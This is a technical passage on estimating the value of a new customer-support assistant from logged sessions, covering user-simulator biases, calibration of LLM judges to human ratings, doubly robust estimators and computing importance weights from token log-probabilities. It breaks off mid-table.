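Simulators imitate customers who buy more accurately than customers who don't. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated and real customers at 1,109 matched points in 374 sales conversations, and placed each response on a scale of stages towards a purchase. The simulated responses were too far along by 0.09 of a stage for people who eventually bought, and by 0.40 for people who didn't. Real non-buyers wrote "busy" or "no thanks", or stopped answering, while their simulated counterparts kept deliberating.

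This kind of error does not cancel when the company compares two versions. Suppose one version asks three questions before it grants a refund and another asks only one. Ratings average 0.8 if the customer reaches the end and 0.2 if they leave. If a real customer has a one-in-ten chance of leaving at each question, the true values of the two versions are about 0.64 and 0.74. If the simulated customer never leaves, the estimate for both versions is 0.8.

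Simulated users can also be too easily satisfied. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a user wanted image files. Simulated users called the result "perfect" both when an agent delivered files and when it only explained how to make them.

Making a simulator more realistic in one respect often makes it less realistic in another. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that two simulators trained on real conversations no longer revealed everything at the start, but had mentioned only 80% and 68% of their assigned goals by the end. A newer model, UserLM-2.0, reached 90%.

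### Labels attached after the fact

Training a simulator on a company's own logs can introduce an error that a better language model will not remove. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, trace this error to the labels that evaluators use to steer the simulator. For example, to test how an assistant handles frustrated customers, evaluators have a model read each complete logged session and attach a label such as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to predict each customer message from the label and the transcript so far. But the assistant in the logged session may have caused the frustration with unhelpful replies. Given the same label, the simulator will write angry messages even to a new assistant that makes no mistakes.

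Their simplest example is an assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of the logged sessions are labeled "bought". A new assistant that always recommends the good item would sell in 80% of sessions. But the simulator receives the label "bought" in half of its sessions and follows that label whatever the assistant recommends, so simulated sales stay at 50%. A test with the old assistant would not reveal the problem, because 50% is the correct figure for that assistant.

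In general, let $z$ be the label. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that even a simulator that has learned the logs perfectly produces a session $s$ with the wrong probability, by the factor

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(s)}{P_\pi(s)}=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid s}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{\pi_0}(z\mid h_t)}{P_{\pi_0}(z\mid h_t,a_t)}\right],$$

where the average runs over the labels that the annotator might give to $s$. Each ratio compares the probability of the label before and after the assistant's reply. In the example, recommending the good item raises the probability of "bought" from 0.5 to 0.8. The factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which turns the true 80% into 50%. If the replies have no effect on the label, every ratio is 1 and the error disappears.

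One might try to correct a labelled simulator by weighting its messages. For a given label, a message's weight is its probability in the new version's sessions with that label, divided by its probability in the old version's sessions with the same label. Suppose customers make request A or request B equally often. The old version succeeds with 100% of A requests and 50% of B requests, while a stricter new version succeeds with 50% of A requests and 10% of B requests. A requests make up 2/3 of the old version's successful sessions and 5/6 of the new version's. The weights for successful sessions are therefore 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, and their variance is 0.125.

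These weights multiply over the session. If the variance at every turn is at least $\eta$, regardless of what happened earlier, the variance of the product is at least $(1+\eta)^T-1$. With $\eta$ = 0.125, this bound is 2.2 after ten turns and 9.5 after twenty. The theorem concerns the weights that would correct the simulator, so a company that averages uncorrected simulations may see no unusual variance, but its estimate is still biased.

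The paper proposes three remedies:

- Use only labels that describe facts from before the session, such as the customer's purchase history.
- Label the customer's state at each turn from the transcript so far, and train the simulator to generate that state before it writes the message.
- Give the simulator the new assistant's system prompt during training and testing, so that it can learn how the meaning of a label changes with the assistant.

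Leaving out the label also removes the bias. Tennenholtz and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, because it means losing control over the kind of customer. The support company may not need that control, since it wants an average over its ordinary customers.

They tested the theory on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT:

| | User turns per session | Sessions with step-by-step refinement | Sessions with highly detailed requests | Sessions with the task unresolved |
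| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users | 4.31 | 48.4% | 11.5% | 85.4% |
| Trained without labels | 3.55 | 32.3% | 11.3% | 91.1% |
| Trained with whole-session labels | 7.37 | 28.7% | 24.5% | 83.2% |
| Trained with turn-by-turn states | 4.78 | 30.2% | 21.1% | 76.8% |

Whole-session labels made conversations much too long, and turn-by-turn states largely fixed this. The paper's claim that these states also resolve the other distortions is too strong. Refinement and detail improved only slightly, and the share of unresolved tasks moved further from the real figure. On all three measures, the simulator without labels was closer to real users than the one with turn-by-turn states.

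The test under a change of policy gave better results. People had shopped for shoes with assistants that differed in their system prompts, and the simulators were trained on nine of these assistants and tested on four new ones. In sessions of six or more turns, the variance in how much simulated users wrote was 7.19 times the human variance with whole-session labels, 1.44 times with turn-by-turn states, and 1.07 times with turn-by-turn states and the assistant's prompt. With a very terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn, compared with 25.4 for the simulator with whole-session labels and 11.8 for the one with turn-by-turn states and the prompt. These results measure only length, and the paper doesn't compare estimated ratings with real ones.

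The last experiment with the four new assistants examined frustration, which appeared in 8% to 13% of real sessions. With the label "ends frustrated", it appeared in 75% to 78% of simulated sessions, whichever assistant was answering. The researchers then replaced the label with a starting mood and a rule that reduced patience after misunderstandings or long-winded replies. After this change, frustration differed between assistants, affecting 38.6% of simulated users with a dry, verbose assistant and 9.8% with an empathetic one.

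### Predicting people who face a new assistant

Any simulator trained on logs has to predict how people will respond to an assistant that none of them has used. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2023) tested such predictions on real people playing a phone game. In the game, a bot acting as a travel agent shows the player one review of a hotel, and the player decides whether to go. The bots follow different strategies. For example, one always shows the best review, while another shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The data contain 87,204 decisions by 245 players, of whom 210 faced one set of six bots and 35 faced a different set.

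A predictor trained only on the first group correctly predicted 82.6% of the second group's decisions. Adding simulated players to the training data raised this to 83.6%, while training on simulated players alone gave 78.6%. Accuracy rose more in hard cases, where 15 copies of the predictor with different random starting points disagreed, from 53.7% to 60.8%. The simulated players combined a few simple rules with a growing chance of making the right choice, and they didn't help without this improvement over time.

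This suggests that human responses carry over to new bots fairly well, and that simulated data work best as a supplement to real data. But a choice between going and staying home is much easier to predict than a customer's next message. Accuracy on single decisions also doesn't show whether the predicted average is right, and a policy's value depends on that average. The data include only players who beat all six bots, so the study provides no evidence about people who gave up.

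### Learned world models

When an assistant mostly uses websites or tools, the missing part of a session is the environment's responses. ADWM, the environment model in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, generates these responses one step at a time. On a shopping site, the agent chooses a search or a click, ADWM generates a representation of the next page, and the agent acts again. ADWM starts each page from random noise and gradually refines the whole representation, so it avoids the early mistakes that can cause later ones when a model writes a page word by word. Errors can still build up from one page to the next. A separate component predicts the reward.

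The paper reports that ADWM ranked agents correctly on a range of multi-step tasks and did better than classic off-policy estimators. A correct ranking helps in choosing between versions, but every estimate could still be too high. The rewards come from benchmark tasks, so the results provide no evidence about human ratings.

ADWM also has a theoretical problem. It steers each generated page towards futures in which the new agent would be likely to take the logged actions. The paper derives this guidance from importance weights but drops the old policy's probabilities, which it treats as unknown. If they were kept, the weights for the future would average to one after every possible page, and the guidance would vanish. That would be correct, because a website's response to a given history and click doesn't depend on which agent clicked. The guidance therefore lets later steps influence earlier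 ones, much as whole-session labels do. This objection follows from the formulas, and the guidance might still help an imperfect model in practice. The guidance also requires gradients through the new agent's probabilities, which a company that rents its model through an API usually can't compute.

### What to fix before the first run

The company should choose its simulator before it sees any estimates for the new version. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the same assistant's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that tries several simulators before choosing one can therefore largely determine its result. The company should also record the simulator's exact model, prompt and sampling settings.

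Logged sessions can help with the choice. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has simulators take over 150 real sessions at an early, middle or late point and compares what follows with the real continuation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses real openings to study how users react when the assistant disagrees with them. *UserArena* (2026) tests both single steps and complete simulated sessions. The support company can also run the simulator with the old version and compare the average judge score with that of the logged sessions. A large difference rules the simulator out, but a small one is weaker evidence in its favor, since the simulator in the two-item example would have passed this check.

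It is safer to take a user's goal from their first message, and facts such as the order number from the company's records. If a model reads the whole logged session and summarises what the customer wanted, the summary may include requests prompted by the session itself. For example, a customer may have asked for a phone call only because the link didn't work.

The stopping rule determines whether simulated customers can leave early. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) use six-turn conversations, which makes models easy to compare. For the support company, a fixed length would remove the early departures that may separate a good version from a bad one. The simulator should decide after each reply whether to continue, up to a generous limit on turns, and the company should record how many sessions reach that limit.

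Finally, the company has to decide how many sessions to generate from each first message. With $K$ randomly chosen first messages and $M$ sessions from each, the variance of the average judge score is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{KM},$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between first messages and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance between sessions that start from the same one. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ten thousand sessions from 10,000 different first messages give a standard error of 0.003, while twenty sessions from each of 500 give 0.009. One session per message is therefore the better use of a fixed budget, with a second session for a few hundred messages to measure $\sigma_W$.

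## Fitting the judge to human ratings

For each session from the new version, the judge should predict the average rating that the company's own customers would give it, which is not the same as the session's quality. If the assistant politely and correctly refuses a refund because the deadline has passed, a reviewer may give the session five stars while the customer gives it one. The turn-by-turn form needs the same prediction from a partial session, so an excellent reply to a customer who is already furious should still get a low score.

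### Satisfaction and success

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, without knowing the outcomes. The customer's task was not completed in 57.5% of the sessions they rated satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all 150 sessions. The ratings therefore carried almost no information about task success.

The judge's prompt affected how well it screened out failed sessions. In a larger set of sessions, 40.2% had failed. When the prompt included the customer's goal and the assistant's tool calls, 20.0% of the sessions the judge accepted had failed, compared with 32.7% when the prompt showed only the conversation and asked how it felt.

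Bodhwani and colleagues advise against releasing a version based on satisfaction alone, so the choice of $Y$ deserves careful thought. But a company that has chosen star ratings needs a judge that predicts star ratings, including the undeserved ones. Real customers probably reward success more than this panel did, since they know what they wanted and can often see whether they got it.

### How well judges agree with people

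On the same 150 sessions, the scores of two frontier judges had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with the panel's ratings, about as high as the 0.85 between people. But the panel consisted of outside readers, and a language model played the customers. Judges seem to agree much less with people who rate their own conversations.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared judges' scores with the ratings that 90 Chinese-speaking users gave to 6,474 replies in their own conversations. Judges that read only the conversation reached correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 with these ratings. Copying the user's own rating of a similar earlier reply reached 0.33, and a judge given a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36. On a separate set of 584 whole sessions, a simple prompt reached 0.16 and the best method 0.28. Most of these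 results come from a small judge, Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 on part of the data, so a frontier judge might do better.

Much of a rating therefore depends on who gives it. This leaves large residuals, which add variance, but it doesn't by itself bias the policy value, because strict and generous customers average out if both versions serve the same people. The company can reduce the residuals by showing the judge each customer's earlier ratings. It has these ratings for both sets of sessions, because the generated sessions start from the first messages of known customers.

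Outside readers also disagree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of whole dialogues. They agreed with each other on 47.4% of pairs and with two judges on 59.0% on average. The judges hardly ever called a tie, while the annotators did in 22% of their ratings. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used five annotators per turn. A judge's agreement with their most common label was 0.34 when only two annotators agreed and 0.63 when all five did.

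A judge's averages over many sessions are more reliable than its scores for single sessions. In *CIRCLED* (2026), a judge's scores for 50 sessions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human scores, but its averages ranked the four sources of these sessions in the same order as people did. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 360 dialogues with coding agents. Agreement on coherence was 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the judge correctly ordered 84.3% of the pairs of systems whose human ratings clearly differed.

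Estimating a policy's value requires scores at the right level, not just in the right order. In the experiments of Bodhwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked 25 agents almost identically, but GPT-5.5 scored them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. Calibration removes a constant difference like this, but it is less effective against errors that depend on which version wrote the replies.

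### Errors that change with the policy

A judge may favour text from its own model family. Bodhwani and colleagues subtracted GPT-5.5's scores for agents from Opus 4.8's and found that the difference was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others, equivalent to half a star on a five-star scale. A company that moved its assistant to a Claude model and kept a Claude judge could mistake such a shift in scores for an improvement. Human ratings of both groups of agents would be needed to tell whether Opus overrates Claude agents or GPT-5.5 underrates them, because this comparison is only between the two judges.

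*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found no such preference. Over 77,481 decisions on multi-turn test items, the extra credit for a judge's own family was 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The results may differ because decisions on specific items depend less on taste than an overall score for service does.

The judge's error can depend as much on a response's style as on the model family. In a pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a judge scored Claude about 16 points higher on a 100-point scale than five annotators did, apparently because of Claude's florid, empathic manner. The judge scored one Gemma model slightly too low on one dimension, and its errors were larger late in the conversation. The pilot covered only 59 scored turns from nine models. The annotators could also see the judge's scores while they rated, which probably pulled their ratings towards the judge's, so the true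 gap may be larger.

The most familiar of these biases is a preference for longer replies regardless of quality. Landesberg and Narayan note that judges often show it, and they include a correction for length in their calibration.

### From judge score to expected rating

Calibration fits a map from raw judge scores to expected human ratings on a labelled sample. Let $b_i$ be the raw score of rated session $i$. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower expected rating. Among all functions $f$ that never fall, it picks the one that minimises

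$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-f(b_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

Suppose the 2,000 rated sessions fall into five groups of 400 with the same raw score:

| Raw judge score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean human rating | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Calibrated score | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The algorithm starts from the lowest score and moves up. When the mean rating falls, as it does from 0.50 to 0.46, the algorithm merges the two groups and gives both their average, 0.48. If the merged group were below the one before it, the algorithm would merge again. The estimator then uses the calibrated score $g(s)=f(b(s))$ in place of the raw score.

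Merging leaves the overall average unchanged, at 0.52 here, so the residuals on the sessions used for fitting always average to zero. The map is also flat beyond the range of raw scores in the fitting data. If the new version produces sessions with a raw score of 0.97, they get 0.64, even if customers would rate them higher.

This map can't correct a length bias, because its only input is the score. Suppose that among sessions with a raw score of 0.8, the mean rating is 0.7 for those with short replies and 0.6 for those with long replies. If 80% of these sessions had short replies under the old version, the calibrated score is 0.68. If only 20% have short replies under the new version, the true mean rating is 0.62, so the calibrated score is 0.06 too high.

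Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage version handles this case:

1. Fit a smooth regression that predicts the rating from the score and the reply length together.
2. Rank the sessions by this prediction.
3. Run isotonic regression from the rank to the human rating.

With length added, the short sessions in the example get 0.7 and the long ones 0.6, which gives the correct 0.62 for the new version. This works only if the old logs contain enough long replies to learn from. In experiments with single replies, adding length improved the ranking of policies.

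For whole sessions, the company should treat words per reply and the number of turns as separate variables. The number of turns depends on the customer as well as the assistant, and a high number may mean that the customer's problem was hard to solve. In generated sessions, it also depends on the user simulator. If simulated customers stay too long, a calibrator that uses the number of turns will produce errors in the ratings.

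In the turn-by-turn form, the company should calibrate each prediction $q$ and then average the results to get $v(h_t)$. Because the calibration map isn't a straight line, calibrating the average generally gives a different number, and the two predictions would no longer cancel.

Some calibration methods are unsuitable for comparing policies. One method that Wang and colleagues tested shifts a judge's scores for a user until their average equals the average of the user's past ratings. This helps predict individual ratings when the assistant's quality stays about the same. But in the refund example, it would pull the estimate for the new version towards the old average of 3.3 stars, although the true value is 4.2. To compare models, Wang and colleagues instead fixed the map on a reference set, so that a better model could still get a higher average.

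### Why a session needs a calibrator that has not seen it

Fitting the calibrator on a session pulls its prediction towards that session's rating, so the session's residual is too small. In the extreme case, a very flexible calibrator reproduces every rating in the sample, which makes every residual and the correction term zero, however badly the calibrator predicts ratings for the new version.

Isotonic regression can do the same to individual sessions. Suppose the session with the highest raw score has a rating of 1.0, and every group below it has a lower average rating. The session then forms its own group, so its calibrated score is 1.0 and its residual is zero. A calibrator fitted without it might have predicted 0.64, leaving a residual of 0.36. With an importance weight of 40, the session's weighted residual would then be 14.4 instead of zero.

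Cross-fitting avoids the problem without setting ratings aside permanently. The company divides its 2,000 rated sessions into five parts $F_1,\dots,F_5$ of 400. For each part, it fits a calibrator $g_{-k}$ on the other 1,600 sessions and computes the estimate with the residuals of the 400 that the calibrator has not seen. It then averages the five results:

$$\hat V=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left[\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}g_{-k}(\tilde s_j)+\frac1{400}\sum_{i\in F_k}w(s_i)\bigl(Y_i-g_{-k}(s_i)\bigr)\right].$$

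The judge in each bracket is fixed before anyone looks at the ratings in $F_k$, so the earlier proof of unbiasedness applies. All sessions from one customer belong in the same part. Otherwise, a calibrator that uses customer history could learn a customer's habits from one session and predict the rating of their next session unusually well.

When they correct with real labels, Landesberg and Narayan score the new sessions with a calibrator fitted on all the labels, which lowers the variance, and use held-out calibrators only for the residuals. The scores and residuals therefore come from slightly different calibrators, but the difference shrinks as the number of labels grows.

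Bodhwani and colleagues reweighted simulated customer types to match human ratings, which raised the correlation between judge scores and task success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting. On a customer type left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68. Combining four judges didn't help either. They didn't use isotonic regression, but their result shows how much worse a fitted correction can perform on new kinds of sessions.

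### When a calibration carries over

Cross-fitting protects against overfitting to particular sessions, but all of these sessions still come from the old version. Transport is the property that a calibration fitted on the logging policy's sessions has zero average error on the target policy's sessions:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-g]=0.$$

Since the policy value is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$ and the judge-only estimate has the expected value $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$, the difference between them is

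$$V(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-g].$$

If the generated sessions are like real ones, the judge-only estimate is therefore unbiased exactly when transport holds.

In the refund example, calibration alone would be enough, because a map that sends the judge's 3.2 to 3.0 and its 4.0 to 4.5 is correct for any mix of link and question sessions. Calibration fails when sessions with the same judge score get different human ratings and the new version changes the proportions of those sessions.

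Suppose a judge gives every session 0.8, whether the assistant clarifies or answers at once. Customers' mean ratings are 0.7 after a clarifying question and 0.5 after an immediate answer, as before. The old version clarifies in 20% of sessions, so calibration maps 0.8 to that version's mean rating, 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. The new version clarifies in 80% of sessions, so its true value is 0.66, but its sessions also get a calibrated score of 0.54, which is 0.12 too low.

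The customers and their first messages are the same in both cases, and only the assistant's behaviour has changed. Landesberg and Narayan stress that this differs from the usual worry, which is that the prompts will change.

Transport can hold even if the judge is wrong about many kinds of session, as long as the errors cancel over the new version's mix. So transport for one new version is little evidence of transport for the next, or for any particular group of customers. Landesberg and Narayan found that a calibration carried over to three new policies but not to a deliberately unhelpful one. Only human ratings of the new version's own sessions can test transport directly.

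The weighted correction doesn't require transport. In the example, the residuals are 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16 for clarifying sessions and 0.5 − 0.54 = −0.04 for the others. With importance weights of 4 and 0.25, the correction is 0.2 × 4 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.12, which brings the estimate to 0.66.

### Prediction-powered inference

Written out for the company's data, prediction-powered inference, which gives every session a weight of 1, is

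$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}g(\tilde s_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-g(s_i)\bigr).$$

Its expected value is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y-g]$. Subtracting the true value gives the bias that Xiang and colleagues derive in *OTROPE*:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y-g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y-g].$$

A judge that is always half a star too generous therefore causes no harm. In the refund example with raw scores, the bias is −0.06 − 0.36 = −0.42 stars, worse than the −0.36 for the judge alone. In the first clarifying example, where the judge overrated both kinds of session, the average residual is −0.12 for the old version and −0.18 for the new one, so the bias is only 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the judge alone.

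Applying prediction-powered inference after calibrating the judge adds almost nothing, because calibration has already brought the average residual on the old version's sessions to about zero. In the example where every session gets 0.54, the unweighted correction is 0.2 × 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0, so the estimate stays at 0.54. Both methods use the average error under the old version, and neither accounts for how that error changes with the policy. In the doubly robust estimate, the weights provide that information.

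### Which number goes where

The estimate has places for human ratings and for judge scores, and exchanging them can remove the protection against judge bias:

| Part of the estimate | Sessions | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge-only estimate | generated with the new version | calibrated judge score |
| Residual, first number | rated sessions in the logs | human rating |
| Residual, number subtracted | the same rated sessions | calibrated judge score, cross-fitted |

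If a company fills in the 8,000 missing ratings with judge scores so that all 10,000 logged sessions can contribute, the correction shrinks to a fifth of its proper size, because each filled-in session has a residual of zero. In the first clarifying example, the correction would be −0.036 instead of −0.18, and the estimate would be 0.80 instead of 0.66.

Landesberg and Narayan's doubly robust formula uses a calibrated judge score $R$ in place of the human rating in every session. It subtracts a prediction of $R$ from $R$ and weights the difference. If the weights are right, the expected value is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$, the average calibrated judge score under the new policy. The correction removes errors in predicting the judge score, but the judge's own bias, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-Y]$, remains in full. Landesberg and Narayan state that this approach relies on transport, which they test separately.

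*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang et al., 2024) proves how imperfect predictions affect the estimator when they enter different parts of it. The paper considers one-shot medical decisions, such as choosing a dose of potassium. For some patients, an expert or a language model supplies an annotation, which predicts what would have happened under a dose the patient didn't receive. Analysts can use these annotations to fit the outcome model, which plays the judge's role here, or add them to the weighted part as if they were observed outcomes, or do both.

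If the annotations enter only the outcome model, the estimate is unbiased however wrong they are. This requires correct weights and some chance of every relevant action under the old policy, and the outcome model must be fitted on separate data. If the annotations enter the weighted part, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[\lambda(h,a)\,\varepsilon(h,a)\bigr],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the annotations for action $a$ in situation $h$, and $\lambda$ is the share of the weighted evidence about that action that comes from annotations. Using them in the outcome model as well leaves this bias unchanged.

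In the first clarifying example, suppose each logged session gets one annotation for the choice that the old version didn't make, and the annotation counts as much as the real rating. The old version clarified in only 20% of sessions, so annotations supply 80% of the evidence about clarifying and 20% of the evidence about answering at once. If the annotations have the judge's errors of 0.2 and 0.1, the bias is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.13. The estimate is 0.79, most of the way back to the uncorrected 0.84. Annotations add the most bias for choices the old version rarely made, which are also the choices where an evaluator would most want to use them.

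Mandyam and colleagues found the same pattern in hospital records, using OpenAI's o1 to predict potassium levels after doses that patients had not received. With 100 annotations, the estimator that used them only in the outcome model had the lowest error of any method. When the annotations also entered the weighted part, the error stayed high even as their number grew. They had to estimate the treatment probabilities in these records, so the proof, which assumes known weights, doesn't strictly cover this test.

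*Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) extends the unbiasedness result to several annotation sources at once, such as experts and language models with different errors. Its method chooses which cases to annotate. Compared with using no annotations, this reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a simulated clinical problem and by 11% in a teaching problem with language-model annotations. Biased annotations in the outcome model can still raise the variance. Both papers deal with single decisions, not whole sessions.

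## Computing the importance weights

In the refund example, the probabilities behind the weights were given, but in practice the company has to get them from the two versions. A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

### Scoring a reply that is already written

To find the probability of a logged reply, the company feeds the model the transcript and then the reply, and reads off the probability the model gives to each token in turn. The model writes nothing itself. This technique, known as teacher forcing, is also how Landesberg and Narayan compute their weights. For a whole session, the steps are:

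1. Rebuild the exact input that the old version received before each reply, including its system prompt and tool descriptions.
2. Score each logged reply under the old version and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Do the same under the new version, with the new system prompt in place of the old one.
4. Add up each version's totals over the session, subtract the old total from the new one, and exponentiate.

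If $a_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of reply $t$, the result is

$$w(s)=\exp\Bigl(\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\bigl[\log\pi(a_{t,k}\mid h_t,a_{t,<k})-\log\pi_0(a_{t,k}\mid h_t,a_{t,<k})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Suppose the request for the order number has two tokens. The old version gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.8, and the new version gives them 0.8 and 1. The log-probabilities add up to −1.61 under the old version and −0.22 under the new one. Subtracting the old sum from the new one gives 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4, the weight from the refund example.

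The sum covers only tokens that the assistant wrote. It leaves out the models' probabilities for the customer's messages and tool results, because the true probabilities of that text cancel. *VESPO*, a method for training language models by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), computes the log-weight as a sum with the other tokens masked out, and exponentiates only at the last step. Multiplying raw probabilities would fail on long sessions. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, close to the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

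Many models write out reasoning before they reply. If the log contains the reasoning, the company can score it together with the reply, and the weights remain correct, although there are many more tokens to score. If the provider hides the reasoning, the probability of the reply is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written first, which nobody can compute exactly.

### What breaks the calculation

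Commercial interfaces often withhold log-probabilities, which Xiang and colleagues give as one reason for avoiding likelihoods altogether. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that some closed interfaces return log-probabilities for tokens the model has just generated but not for text that the caller supplies. Under this restriction, the company can still compute the old version's half of the weight if it saved the log-probabilities when the replies were written, but it cannot compute the new version's half, because the new version never wrote those replies.

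If the company saves only the text of a reply, it may not recover the original tokens when it splits the text again, because different token sequences can produce the same text. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports this mismatch in multi-turn logs. When it happens, the company scores a sequence that the old version did not write. Saving the token IDs along with the text prevents this. If the two versions split text differently, each has to score the reply in its own tokens, and only the totals for the whole reply are comparable. These totals leave out the probability of other splits of the same text.

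The probabilities can be wrong even when the tokens are right. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that two programs running the same model assign slightly different probabilities to a token because they differ in numerical precision and in the order in which they add numbers. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found cases with Qwen3-8B where even the most likely next token changed.

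Such small errors add up over a reply. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Landesberg and Narayan included a target policy that was a copy of the logging policy. Every weight should have been 1, but the weights varied enough to reduce the effective sample size to 26% of the actual one. Random, independent errors of about 8% in each token's ratio are enough to cause this over 200 tokens.

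*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates this error from real differences between models by scoring the text again with the old model on the new program. Any gap between the new and original scores comes from the program, since the model is the same. The support company can make this comparison with its saved log-probabilities, and should run both models on the program that served the customers if it can.

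Sampling settings are another source of error. With top-p sampling at 0.95, the assistant keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% of the probability, then rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the kept tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, and the company forgets to rescale the old version's probabilities. Each is then about 2% too small, and the weight for a 200-token response is about 57 times too large. The company also needs to account for the temperature setting, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Teams may not know their settings. A survey in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) traced such mismatches in model training partly to software defaults and inherited configuration files.

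Rescaling can't correct for tokens that the old version could never write. If the new version samples from all tokens and each token it writes has a 2% chance of being one that the old version excludes, only 1.8% of its 200-token replies could appear in the logs. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies for training, either applying the old exclusions to the new model as well or switching off truncation when collecting data. Only the second works for evaluation, because the first changes the policy the company wants to evaluate. If only the new version truncates, logged replies that contain a token it excludes correctly get a weight of zero, which causes no bias but may leave few usable sessions.

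The extreme case is a version that always picks the most likely token. It has only one possible reply to each transcript, so its logs contain no evidence about any other reply. Teacher forcing still returns a probability such as 0.3 for the logged reply, but the true probability was 1. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* reports this problem in its comparison with weighted estimators and calls the resulting ratios proxies.

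Missing context has a similar effect. A provider may add a system prompt that the company can't see, and agent software may shorten, replace or insert parts of the conversation before the model reads it, as *Polar* (2026) notes. The saved transcript then differs from what the old version read, so probabilities computed from it are not the ones the old version used to generate its responses.

The logs may mix several old versions. Suppose each version opens a session by either asking for the order number or sending a link. Version A asks with probability 0.2 and version B with probability 0.6, and the company assigned half of its customers to each at random. The question then opens 40% of sessions. For a new version that asks 80% of the time, the weight is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the question and 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 for the link. If the company used version A's probabilities for all sessions, the weights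 would be 4 and 0.25 and would average 1.75, whereas correct weights average 1 when overlap holds.

With $\lambda_k$ as the share of customers assigned to version $k$, the weight of a longer session is

$$w(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)}{\sum_k\lambda_k P_{\pi_k}(s)}.$$

The company has to multiply the reply probabilities within each version before averaging over versions. If the log records which version answered, the company can use that version's probabilities instead of averaging.

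### How the weights grow with length

Suppose all of these problems are solved and the two versions are very similar. At some point in a reply, there are two possible next tokens. The old version gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new version gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The token ratios are therefore 1.1 and 0.9. They average 1, and their squares average 1.01.

If the squared ratio averages 1.01 at every token, whatever came before, the squared weight of $N$ tokens averages $1.01^N$. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for independent token ratios. Dividing the number of rated sessions by this average gives the approximate effective sample size. For the company's 2,000 rated sessions:

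| Assistant tokens per session | Average squared weight | Effective sample size | Effective sample size if the squared token ratio averages 1.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
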